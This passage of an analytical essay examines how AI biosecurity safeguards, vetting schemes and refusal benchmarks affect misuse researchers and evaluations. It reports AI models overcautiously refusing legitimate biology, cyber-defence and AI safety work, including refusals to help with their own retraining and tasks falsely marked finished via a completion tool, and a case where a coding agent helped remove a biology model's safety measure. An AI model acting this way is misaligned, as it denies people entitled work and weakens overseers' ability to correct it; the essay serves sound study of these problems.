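Outside testers with deeper access face the same pressure. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, the research group METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. These testers can see things ordinary customers cannot, but they work by arrangement with the developer. A government institute can probably withstand a dispute with Anthropic more easily than a small nonprofit can.

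Anthropic also has interests in biology. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story, the company intends to run drug programmes, has the chief executive of Novartis on its board, and reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for a biotechnology start-up. Some applicants to its life sciences programme may therefore be future competitors. The story gives no sign that Anthropic has favoured anyone, and reports that the company wants to work on diseases that others neglect. But a rejected drug developer who could not appeal would have no way to find out whether favouritism had affected the decision.

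A provider could reduce these worries with little effort by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for each refusal and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. It could also promise not to withdraw access because of what a researcher finds. The provider would still be in charge of safety, but it would be harder for it to exclude a critic without explanation.

### Who else could do the vetting

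*Know Your Scientist* would rely on research institutions, because they already vet people through hiring, training and reviews of biosafety and ethics. The provider would not have to repeat that work, and the institution would share responsibility for what its researchers did. Verification should be quick for a university virologist. A policy institute also hires and supervises its staff, but it usually has no biosafety review that could be extended to cover a new kind of work, and a freelancer has no institution to do the vetting.

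*Catching bugs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines the US Federal Select Agent Program as a possible model for regulating AI. The programme relies on government powers that a university lacks. People and organisations that work with listed pathogens and toxins must register with one of two federal agencies and accept inspections. IAPS thinks the programme has had a positive effect overall. An AI provider could accept this registration as proof that a laboratory had passed an official check, but analysts who never handle pathogens would have no registration to show.

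Government vetting would also make access depend on foreign policy, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed. A researcher assessing a government's own biodefence programme would have to get access from officials who might dislike her conclusions.

A neutral body could avoid some of this. *Biosecurity Seal of Approval*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes standards for judging organisations that do especially risky research, such as experiments that show how to make a vaccine ineffective. More recently, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), also for NTI, addresses access to AI directly. A seal that several AI companies accepted would save researchers from applying to each one, and no single company could take it away.

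The seal would need different standards for misuse researchers, because its proposed requirements are for institutions that run experiments. A body vetting an evaluator should ask how she stores dangerous answers, who else can read them, when she deletes them and whom she tells about a serious finding. It could also ask for a written test plan and evidence that she has handled sensitive results responsibly before. A small nonprofit in Brazil could meet those conditions just as well as a large American university, if the vetting body had staff who could check them there.

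Researchers who fail the vetting could still get some of what they need from those who pass. Under a rule like the cyber programme's on services for customers, a vetted evaluator could run the policy analyst's questions on an unrestricted model and return a report with the hazardous details removed. The analyst would have to trust the evaluator's judgement of the answers, but she would not need a laboratory or have to keep dangerous text on her own computer.

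## Can safeguards tell misuse research from misuse?

Identity checks would matter much less if a filter could tell from the text alone whether a request was dangerous. Four studies from 2026 measured how well safeguards make this distinction, three using biology questions and one using requests from students defending computer networks.

### Suspicious words and hidden hazards

The refusal rates of 7% to 74% given earlier for legitimate biology tasks come from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). It tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, many of which mention viruses, toxins or disease, and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. In one hidden-hazard task, an agent can discover that it is helping to make a toxin only by examining a protein sequence. The matching routine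 task openly names a snake toxin but resembles work on antivenoms.

Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 set-ups, each pairing one of ten models from four developers with agent software, and ran every task three times. A good safeguard would refuse few routine tasks and many tasks with a hidden hazard. The set-ups refused only 1% to 62% of the tasks with a hidden hazard, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than that. Set-ups that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match), so the stricter ones caught more hazards mainly because they refused more of everything.

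Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which blocked requests before the agent could analyse the data. This would explain why refusals depended so much on a request's wording. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues also tested whether the agents would do better if they thought about the risk first, by asking them to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. The gain is small, and the sample was also small because the filters still blocked many requests before the agents could judge them. The instructions also warned that a task might raise a biosecurity concern, and this warning may have helped as much as the reasoning. In one set-up, GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks reached 20%,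 compared with 4% in the ordinary runs, which suggests that it had become more cautious about all tasks.

The test put filters that react to words at a disadvantage, because the routine tasks were full of alarming terms and the specialists had kept the most obvious ones out of the hidden-hazard set. The results are good evidence that wording matters, but they don't show how often a biologist meets a refusal in a normal week. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that a provider should answer every routine task, since some involve dual-use methods, and they expect providers to draw the line in different places.

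### Why refusal rates misrank models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how well models distinguish riskier requests from benign ones, because a test that only counts refusals gives its best score to a model that refuses everything. Each of its 47 tasks, mostly in protein design, is paired with three targets, making 141 prompts. The benign target is a human protein. The borderline target comes from a pathogen that needs high containment or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The dual-use target is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. In May 2026 the researchers put each prompt to 19 models five times, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

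To compare the models, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, which subtracts the false-positive rate from the hit rate:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

Suppose one filter blocks 95 of 100 dangerous prompts and 90 of 100 benign ones. Its J, the difference between those two rates, is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A second filter blocks 80 of the dangerous prompts and 5 of the benign ones, so its J is 0.75. The first filter blocks more than twice as many prompts, but its blocks are almost useless for telling whether a prompt was dangerous. A perfect filter has a J of 1, and one that blocks both kinds equally often has a J of 0.

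The table gives results for seven of the 19 models. For the first J, the dual-use prompts count as the dangerous ones. For the second, the dangerous prompts are a separate set of 15 that ask for something plainly harmful and have no defensive purpose.

| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J (dual-use) | Plainly harmful refused | J (plainly harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
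| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.00 | 1.3% | 0.01 |

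Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts and was among the worst at telling dangerous prompts from the rest. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusals but had the highest J under both definitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored poorly under one definition and very well under the other, so a J score means little unless its publisher says which prompts count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is the harder test, but their online dashboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, ranks models by the plainly harmful version.

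The choice matters to biologists because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. One is a request for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. If refusing it counts as a hit, a model gets credit for blocking drug development. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that no independent experts judged whether each refusal in the borderline and dual-use groups was right.

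J also gives equal weight to missed dangers and needless refusals, which supporters of broad blocking would reject. They might prefer Claude Opus 4.5 to Grok 4.20, because it refused every dual-use prompt while Grok let almost one in five through. That preference is harder to defend on the plainly harmful prompts, since both models refused all of them and Grok refused far fewer benign prompts.

Wording alone cannot explain these refusals, because the three versions of each task were worded so similarly. Refusals also depended on the kind of task. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues think Anthropic's safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the answer, though they did not test this by removing keywords.

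A stricter safeguard can score worse, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, and 21 of them were benign. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so refusing more could only lower J, which fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, but their benchmark contains no jailbreaks, so it cannot show whether protection against disguised requests improved.

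### Questions close to the boundary

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe the design behind SecureBio's comparison of 52 models. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted researchers testing safeguards |
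| Dual-use research | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

Each model received each prompt ten times, as a single question without tools. On the 398 prompts in the two restricted tiers, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the benign prompts. Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models were the main exceptions. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the benign prompts and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

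Most of the benign prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were borderline, meaning they discussed a risky subject without asking for anything hazardous. Marshall and colleagues take this as a sign that the safeguards are too strict with borderline prompts, not that they block biology in general. They also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical requests.

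Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the benign prompts in BioTIER but 77% of those in RefusalBench. This is most likely because BioTIER's benign prompts cover biology broadly, while nearly all of RefusalBench's concern designing or analysing proteins. A model's false-positive rate therefore depends on the kind of work being tested, and a rate measured for one kind of biologist can't be assumed to hold for another, especially not for a misuse researcher.

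BioTIER records whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct or useful to an attacker. It doesn't test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English. Several AI companies helped pay for its development, although Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no part in the prompts or the analysis.

### Changes after release

A provider can change its filter without releasing a new model, and SecureBio has found several providers doing so. Marshall and colleagues first tested four models in the spring and retested them on 2 July 2026. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) then reported regular tests from October. All the tests used the same prompts.

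| Model | Period in 2026 | Restricted prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
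| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly, staying near 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Steady, near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |

The source of the refusals is the clearest sign of a deliberate change. In the first test, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model itself. By July, almost all came from a separate filter, so Google had probably added the filter or made it much stricter. SecureBio traced the changes in Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to filters too.

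In late October, Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the 144 benign prompts and refused about 90. Only 60 of the prompts are close to the boundary, so at least 30 of the refusals must have concerned ordinary biology, such as biochemistry or genetics. A week later, it refused about 62 prompts, nearly all of which could have been close to the boundary.

If the restricted prompts are treated as the dangerous ones, Opus 5.5's J rose from about 0.36 to about 0.56, still below the roughly 0.73 that Sonnet 4.6 scored in April. Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 refused far more harmless questions than Sonnet 4.6, though it caught slightly more hazards. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Claude Fable 5.1, and in November said it had continued to reduce false positives since that model's release. SecureBio's figures come from outside the company, unlike the 85% fall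 in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August.

These changes are evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and usefulness. Google's model refused many more restricted prompts but few additional benign ones. Anthropic's model answered many more benign prompts, while its answers to restricted prompts increased only slightly. But BioTIER's restricted prompts are all direct questions, so it would not have shown whether Anthropic's looser filter also let through more disguised requests.

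### When users say they have permission

Misuse researchers often try to explain themselves when a request fails. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose. Across three models from 2024, 12.2% of the conversations ended in a refusal. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3, an open-weight model.

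Requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", failed 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The models refused 43.8% of the students' requests about securing a system's settings and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. However, keywords alone predicted refusals poorly, while a measure of each request's overall meaning predicted them well. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a request's similarity to harmful content, a broader trigger than a list of banned words.

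Mentioning permission seemed to make refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, or treated them as a sign that the request was sensitive. When the researchers removed the claims and tried again, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

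This finding is less secure than it looks. Campbell and colleagues reworded requests that a model had refused, but some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any change. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of permission. Their percentages imply that only about ten conversations fit that description, so the rate would have changed considerably if the model had responded differently in two or three of them.

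Their method of counting refusals adds doubt. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including warnings that something is "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had marked half of these as refusals, but the researchers judged only 35% of the 200 to be refusals. The published agreement rate implies that about 35 of the 100 marked answers were not refusals and about 5 of the 100 unmarked ones were. If the same error rates held across all 2,390 conversations, the two kinds of mistake would roughly cancel out and the refusal rate would still be about 12%. But the program would have misjudged many conversations, perhaps more often when the subject was malware.

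RefusalBench included a smaller test of the same idea in biology. Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for 36 prompts and five models. One version described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. The two Claude models in the test still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt.

Campbell and colleagues consider the models' response to claims of permission a failure, because permission in real security work is explicit and can be checked. But a model that has only the text can't check it, and attackers can make the same claim. Explaining her purpose is therefore unlikely to help a misuse researcher, and could hurt her, unless the provider can confirm what she says.

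### Why rare attackers make most blocks mistaken

Even when a filter has a high J, most of the people it blocks can be honest, because attackers are so rare. In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000,000 sessions with a model are malicious and 1,000 come from misuse researchers, many of whom ask for the same restricted content an attacker would want.

| Group | Sessions | Share blocked | Sessions blocked |
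|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 10 | 99% | about 10 |
| Misuse researchers | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Everyone else | 998,990 | 1% | about 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | about 10,900 |

The filter stops about 10,900 sessions, of which about 1 in 1,100 are malicious, so a block is very weak evidence against the person who receives it. The low proportion alone does not mean that the filter is too strict, because in the earlier illustration of expected costs, a provider should block once more than about 1 in 100,000 of the people asking mean harm.

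The filter is much better at separating attackers from the public than from misuse researchers. Its J is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 when the comparison group is the public, but only 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 when it is misuse researchers. The second figure is barely higher than Kimi K2.6's score for telling dual-use prompts from benign ones. A benchmark whose benign prompts were all ordinary biology would produce only the 0.98.

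If the provider improved the filter until it blocked only 0.1% of everyone else's sessions, it would block about 9,000 fewer sessions, a large gain for students, patients and biologists. It would still block the same 900 sessions from misuse researchers, because their requests resemble an attacker's. Those sessions would then make up nearly half of all blocked sessions.

Rules based on repeated blocks can make this worse. Suppose the million sessions belong to a million different users who each send 20 requests, the percentages in the table apply to every request independently, and the provider reviews anyone with at least five blocks. Only about one ordinary user would reach five by chance, but practically all the attackers and misuse researchers would, so reviewers would face about 1,000 researchers and 10 attackers. Real blocks aren't independent, since a virologist who is refused once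 will probably be refused again, so many biologists would also appear on the list. Even so, requiring repeated blocks removes casual users from the list much faster than it removes people who study misuse.

A reviewer could try to tell researchers from attackers using information the filter lacks, such as a registered test plan or an institution that will vouch for the account. With 1,000 researchers and 10 attackers flagged, clearing 95% of the researchers would still leave 50 under suspicion, or five for every attacker.

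### Misuse researchers are missing from the data

The three biology studies show that safeguards often refuse legitimate work, and how often depends heavily on the model, the date and the kind of biology. The competition data show that 2024 models sometimes refused cyber defenders, especially when their work resembled an attack. None of the four studies sampled misuse researchers or collected requests from their work, so nobody has directly measured how often safeguards block these researchers.

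BioTIER comes closest to testing whether safeguards can tell misuse research from misuse. Its benign tier includes questions about biosecurity policy, the history and diplomacy of weapons programmes, and the ethics of discussing how such programmes keep their secrets. A policy analyst could ask any of these. But only 18 of the 542 prompts cover these themes, six on each, and specialists wrote them for the test.

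The overall scores put only a loose upper limit on how often the models would refuse her requests. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of the 144 benign prompts. If all of those were among the 60 close to the boundary, it refused 57% of that group. The same calculation gives roughly 25% to 33% for most of the other Claude models in the original comparison. It gives no useful limit for Opus 5.5 in early November, when the model was refusing about 62 benign prompts, more than the 60 in the group. These figures are maximums for the group as a whole, and the refusal rate on her own themes could have been higher or lower.

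BioTIER treats the person asking as an ordinary member of the public, so it counts refusing an evaluator's or red-teamer's most dangerous questions as correct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives BioTIER results for a new model, describes the test as measuring refusals "under a specified policy for general users". Marshall and colleagues recommend separate access, with stricter vetting, for people who test what a model can still do after its developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge. If a developer followed this advice, its model could have a perfect BioTIER score and still refuse every evaluator who used an ordinary account.

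A direct study would not be hard to design. Policy institutes, evaluators and the organisers of uplift trials could record the requests they send over several months and the result of each. Specialists who did not know the results could then separate requests that seek hazardous content from those that only discuss it. Refusals of requests that only discuss hazardous content would be errors that a more precise filter could fix. The requests that seek it would show how much research depends on verified access.

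## What blocking does to risk assessments

We can work out how a block affects misuse researchers' results even without knowing how often safeguards block them. That effect bears on how much defensive value a provider gives up by refusing an honest request (D in the earlier comparison). Supporters of broad blocking can treat D as close to zero if researchers can work around the blocks, but not if the blocks lead researchers to tell a government that a dangerous model is harmless.

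### A refusal scored as inability

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 virology tasks. The model refuses 40, solves 45 and gets 15 wrong. If her software marks every response right or wrong, it counts the refusals as wrong and reports a score of 45%. If she leaves out the refused tasks, the score is 45 out of 60, or 75%. The model's true capability could be anywhere from 45%, if it would have failed all 40 refused tasks, to 85%, if it would have solved them all.

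The 75% figure is right only if the refused tasks are about as hard for the model as the others, and a filter does not choose tasks at random. If the filter mostly blocks advanced work, the model might be able to solve only 20 of the 40 refused tasks, and its true capability would be 65%. If the filter blocks easy questions because they contain alarming words, the model might be able to solve 36 of the 40, and its true capability would be 81%.

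A bigger test does not narrow this range: with 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, the limits are still 45% and 85%. Repeating refused requests helps if refusals are partly random. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of refusal, three attempts at each task would leave about six of the original 100 tasks without an answer. But a filter that reacts to the subject will block all three attempts, and many repeated attempts can make a researcher look like an attacker.

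Vague answers, such as those OpenAI's models give the public on dual-use questions, are harder to handle than refusals because the evaluator's software would probably mark them as wrong. If 10 of the 15 wrong answers were deliberately vague, the model might have been able to solve as many as 95 tasks. The evaluator would have to read the answers to notice this.

Refusals do not always change the conclusion. If human experts score 30% on the same tasks, the model beats them even at the bottom of its range. If they score 60%, the evaluator cannot tell which is better, and would be wrong to conclude from a headline score of 45% that the experts are better.

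A careful evaluator would therefore write that the model solved at least 45% of the tasks and refused another 40%. She would separately report its 75% success rate on the tasks it didn't refuse, describe the refused tasks, and say how well human experts did on them, so that readers could judge whether 75% is a fair estimate for the whole set. She would also record the dates, the type of account, and whether the model or a separate filter refused. For some refused tasks, she could substitute a harmless equivalent, such as the same laboratory problem with a microbe that doesn't cause disease, though this would test a slightly different skill.

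### When another model answers

A fallback to a weaker model is easier to overlook than a refusal, because every task still gets an answer. Suppose the model under test would solve 80% of the tasks, the fallback model would solve 50%, and the provider sends 40 of the 100 tasks to the fallback. If all the tasks are equally hard, the combined score is 68%, which is too low for the model under test and too high for the fallback. The evaluator should count the 40 fallback answers as refusals and report that the model under test solved 48 tasks and could have solved up to 88.

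The order of the questions can also affect scores, because a fallback on Anthropic's API can carry over to later turns. A toxicology question at the start may therefore lower the score on harmless questions that follow. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this.

The evaluators who searched their Claude Fable 5 logs for substituted answers found them, but the search took time. An evaluator who did not know to check would have published a score for Claude Fable 5 that included another model's answers.

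A researcher's earlier requests may also affect which model she can use. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic restricted suspicious accounts to older, less capable models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the use of those models in the bird flu case to filters on the stronger ones, so Leong may be describing the effect of the filters rather than a separate limit on accounts. If such a limit exists, a red-teamer could trigger it mid-study, and her later results would come from a weaker model than her earlier ones.

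### Safeguards that shift between runs

An evaluator who repeats a test each year to measure how fast AI is improving needs the safeguards to stay the same, but they change. SecureBio ran the BioTIER tests repeatedly and found that one filter changed a great deal within a week.

Safeguards also tend to tighten as models improve. Anthropic said it restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions because its current models are better at complex scientific research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. An outside researcher's results can therefore get worse even as the models get better.

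Suppose last year's model refused 5 of the 100 tasks and solved 50, while this year's refuses 40 and solves 45. The headline score, which counts refusals as failures, has fallen from 50% to 45%, but the share of attempted tasks solved has risen from 53% to 75%. Without refusals, last year's model would have solved between 50 and 55 tasks and this year's would solve between 45 and 85, so the new model could be slightly worse or much better. A ministry that saw only the headline scores might conclude that the risk had peaked.

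Trials with volunteers are more exposed to filter changes because they can last for weeks. If the provider tightens its filter halfway through, volunteers who start late get less help from the model than those who started early, while the group with only the internet is unaffected. Organisers can limit the damage by spreading both groups evenly over the trial. They can also send the model the same questions every day, so that they at least know when the filter changed.

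SecureBio's figures show that filters change. No misuse researcher appears to have published a case of such a change spoiling a study, but an evaluator who did not run daily checks might never find out.

### Help refused with coding and grading

Refusals can also obstruct researchers who don't want a dangerous answer. The best evidence comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model played the user and made up the results of any commands the assistant ran.

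The tasks concerned AI safety, not biology. In some, the assistant had to help make a model less inclined to preserve itself or less likely to report innocent people to the authorities. Others had ordinary aims, such as improving a model's mathematics. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the safety research. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

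The aim of the research affected refusals most. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 refused requests with safety-related aims far more often than those with ordinary aims, but whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model had no overall effect. Some refusals included arguments for the behaviour that the researchers wanted to reduce. Others included objections to the model taking part in its own training, or calls for human approval because the change was so broad. Letting the models reason before answering slightly reduced refusals by the early Opus 4.5 and made little difference to Sonnet 4.5.

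The test provoked some of the refusals. The model playing the user was told to convince the assistant that the task was against its interests, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound objectionable. In one example, it turned a mathematics project into one that taught models to do students' homework instead of explaining it. When Souly and colleagues removed those instructions from the ordinary tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer of them, though the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more. The simulated refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the models would refuse a working researcher.

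Two refusals happened outside the simulation, while the institute's staff were doing their own work. In one, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text that described the test scenarios. The model refused to assist with research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities. In the other, a researcher wanted help editing transcripts so that models under test would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. The early Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

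Souly and colleagues call these cases rare and anecdotal, and both models are now old. But the people who were refused worked for a government institute with early access to one of the models, and the first of them only wanted text formatted. The explanation worked once and failed once, which is too little evidence to outweigh the finding that cyber defenders who said they had permission were refused more often.

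In the simulation, models working without a user had a tool for reporting that a task was finished. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused a task by using this tool without attempting the task. A scoring program that checked only the finished work would record this refusal as a failure. After two or three automatic reminders, the models sometimes did what they had refused to do, so the number of reminders can also change a score.

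Evaluators also have to choose how to count refusals. The model that ran the simulation could rewind a conversation and try another approach. If the assistant refused at first and helped on the second try, it counts as refusing if any refusal counts, as not refusing if only the last attempt counts, and as refusing half the time if every attempt counts. Souly and colleagues kept these three measures separate. Evaluators who publish a single refusal rate should say which measure they used.

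If a model refuses to help with grading, that could bias a result as well as delay it. Suppose the organisers of an uplift trial ask a model to grade 100 written plans, of which 20 are good enough to be dangerous. The model refuses to grade 15 of the dangerous plans and grades everything else correctly. Only 5 of the 85 graded plans are dangerous, so the organisers would report about 6% when the true figure is 20%. Human experts could grade the missing 15. This example is invented, and the institute's cases involved neither biology nor grading.

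### Topics that researchers avoid

Some researchers drop a subject before sending any requests because they fear losing their accounts. The main evidence for this is still the testimony collected by Longpre and colleagues, who propose protecting researchers' accounts.

Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic had banned scientists whose intentions it could not establish, and these bans may have added to the worry. They should not alarm an evaluator who uses her own name and a university address, because the banned users had concealed where they were or what they were doing. But the bans could reasonably worry a red-teamer who has to disguise her requests.

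Even people who have seen a user's conversation with a model may be unable to tell whether it was a test. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that users have asked Claude, Gemini and Grok how to make biological weapons. People familiar with the exchanges said it was unclear whether the users were making real attempts or testing the models. The summary does not say that any company closed a tester's account by mistake.

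If researchers avoid the most dangerous subjects, published studies will mostly cover safer ones, and even a government that reads every study will miss the risks nobody tested. The size of this gap is unknown. A survey could ask researchers which biology projects they have abandoned and why, but it would have to promise them anonymity, because many hope to keep working with the AI providers concerned.

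### The CDC and the hantavirus outbreak

The most serious report of blocked work concerns public health staff rather than misuse researchers. The Wall Street Journal found that Claude's restrictions had hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. In spring 2026, Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship that had left Argentina on 1 April. By 12 May there were 11 confirmed or probable cases and three deaths among the 147 passengers and crew, according to KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case* (2026).

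Outlets that repeated the story describe the harm differently. Digital Trends writes that the restrictions "reportedly interfered" with researchers who were trying to work with information about a pathogen, while The Next Web writes that Claude blocked them. "Interfered" could mean that Claude refused only a few questions. Neither outlet says which model the researchers used, how many of them had trouble, what they asked, or whether the response to the outbreak slowed down. The case is evidence that safeguards got in the way of legitimate work in an emergency, but not that anyone became ill as a result.

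Fable 5, which has an unusually broad filter, came out on 9 June, after most of the outbreak. CDC (2026) announced the end of its response on 24 June. Earlier Claude models had biology filters too. In May, a user called pell described in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The filter paused the chat and offered to continue it with Sonnet 4, an older model. This is a single unverified post, but it fits what the CDC researchers reportedly experienced.

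A misuse researcher could easily have met the same obstacle, though nobody has reported such a case. If a health ministry had asked an analyst whether the outbreak was deliberate, her questions would have mentioned both the virus and weapons.

### A biosecurity study that met no refusals

Some misuse studies proceed without refusals. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe an experiment for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In March 2026, one of the three used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to undo a safety measure in a specialised biology AI model. She had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology. She finished in a weekend, and the agent didn't refuse any requests or ask about her purpose.

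The three researchers judged the risk from this model to be low because other public models already outperform it. Before publication, they sent a draft to AI companies and government institutes and offered to delay publication, for example by up to 90 days, if anyone needed time to respond.

The experiment shows that an outsider with an ordinary commercial tool could complete a study of real value to biosecurity. It cannot show that misuse researchers rarely meet refusals, because it had no comparison group and only one participant, who already knew how to build AI systems. It also took place before Anthropic released Fable 5. The work was mostly programming, which may be why the safeguards did not block it.

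Together with the UK institute's experience, this result is awkward for supporters of the current safeguards. An Anthropic model refused to format some text for government safety researchers, while an Anthropic agent helped a stranger weaken a biological safeguard. The models and dates may differ, and two anecdotes prove little about how often this happens, but in these cases the refusal did not reflect which request was riskier.

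Righetti and colleagues want AI companies to extend their filters to this kind of work and perhaps reserve it for approved users. If the companies agree, a team that repeats the experiment from an ordinary account may be refused. That refusal would be a useful result, because it would mean the gap had closed. It would be a problem only if the team wanted to measure how much more a newer agent could do without the filter.

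### How well the evidence supports each loss

The losses in the table range from events that someone has recorded to effects that are likely but have no published example.

| Loss | What someone has recorded | What remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that understate ability | High refusal rates on biology tests | A government relies on such a score and underestimates a model |
| Answers from the wrong model | Substituted answers in tests of Fable 5, which the evaluators found | Published scores that mix two models without saying so |
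| Changing safeguards | Large changes in filters between SecureBio's tests | A misuse study with a false trend |
| Refused help | Two refusals at the UK AI Security Institute, both in AI safety work | Delays or biased grading in biology studies |
| Avoided topics | Researchers' own accounts of holding back | Abandoned studies of biological risk |
| Slower outbreak work | Press reports about CDC researchers | Delays that affected patients, or blocked work on whether an outbreak was deliberate |

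The recorded losses are mostly small. Researchers had to search logs, rewrite a request or format the text themselves. A wrongly reassuring report would be more serious, and it would be hard to detect because readers can't tell from a published average that some of the failures were refusals. The evidence is therefore enough to reject a value of zero for D, but not to support a particular figure.

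### Who can test without the safeguards

Developers can avoid most of these problems by testing versions of their models without safeguards, as Anthropic did in its trials of weapons planning. They also decide which results to publish.

Government institutes get some of this access by agreement. For its study of refusals, the UK AI Security Institute had a version of Opus 4.5 before its release. It could also read the Anthropic models' full chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It could not do this for GPT-5, so what even a government institute can see depends on the company. Early access did not prevent refusals. The reasons the models gave suggest that the refusals came from their training, in which case switching off a separate filter would not have helped. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need a version that its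 developer has trained differently.

The third group is contractors such as the microbiologist David Relman, who tested a company's chatbot before its release, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which carries the New York Times report. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the model, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The public knows from his account that a serious failure occurred, but other researchers cannot repeat his test or check whether the company fixed the problem.

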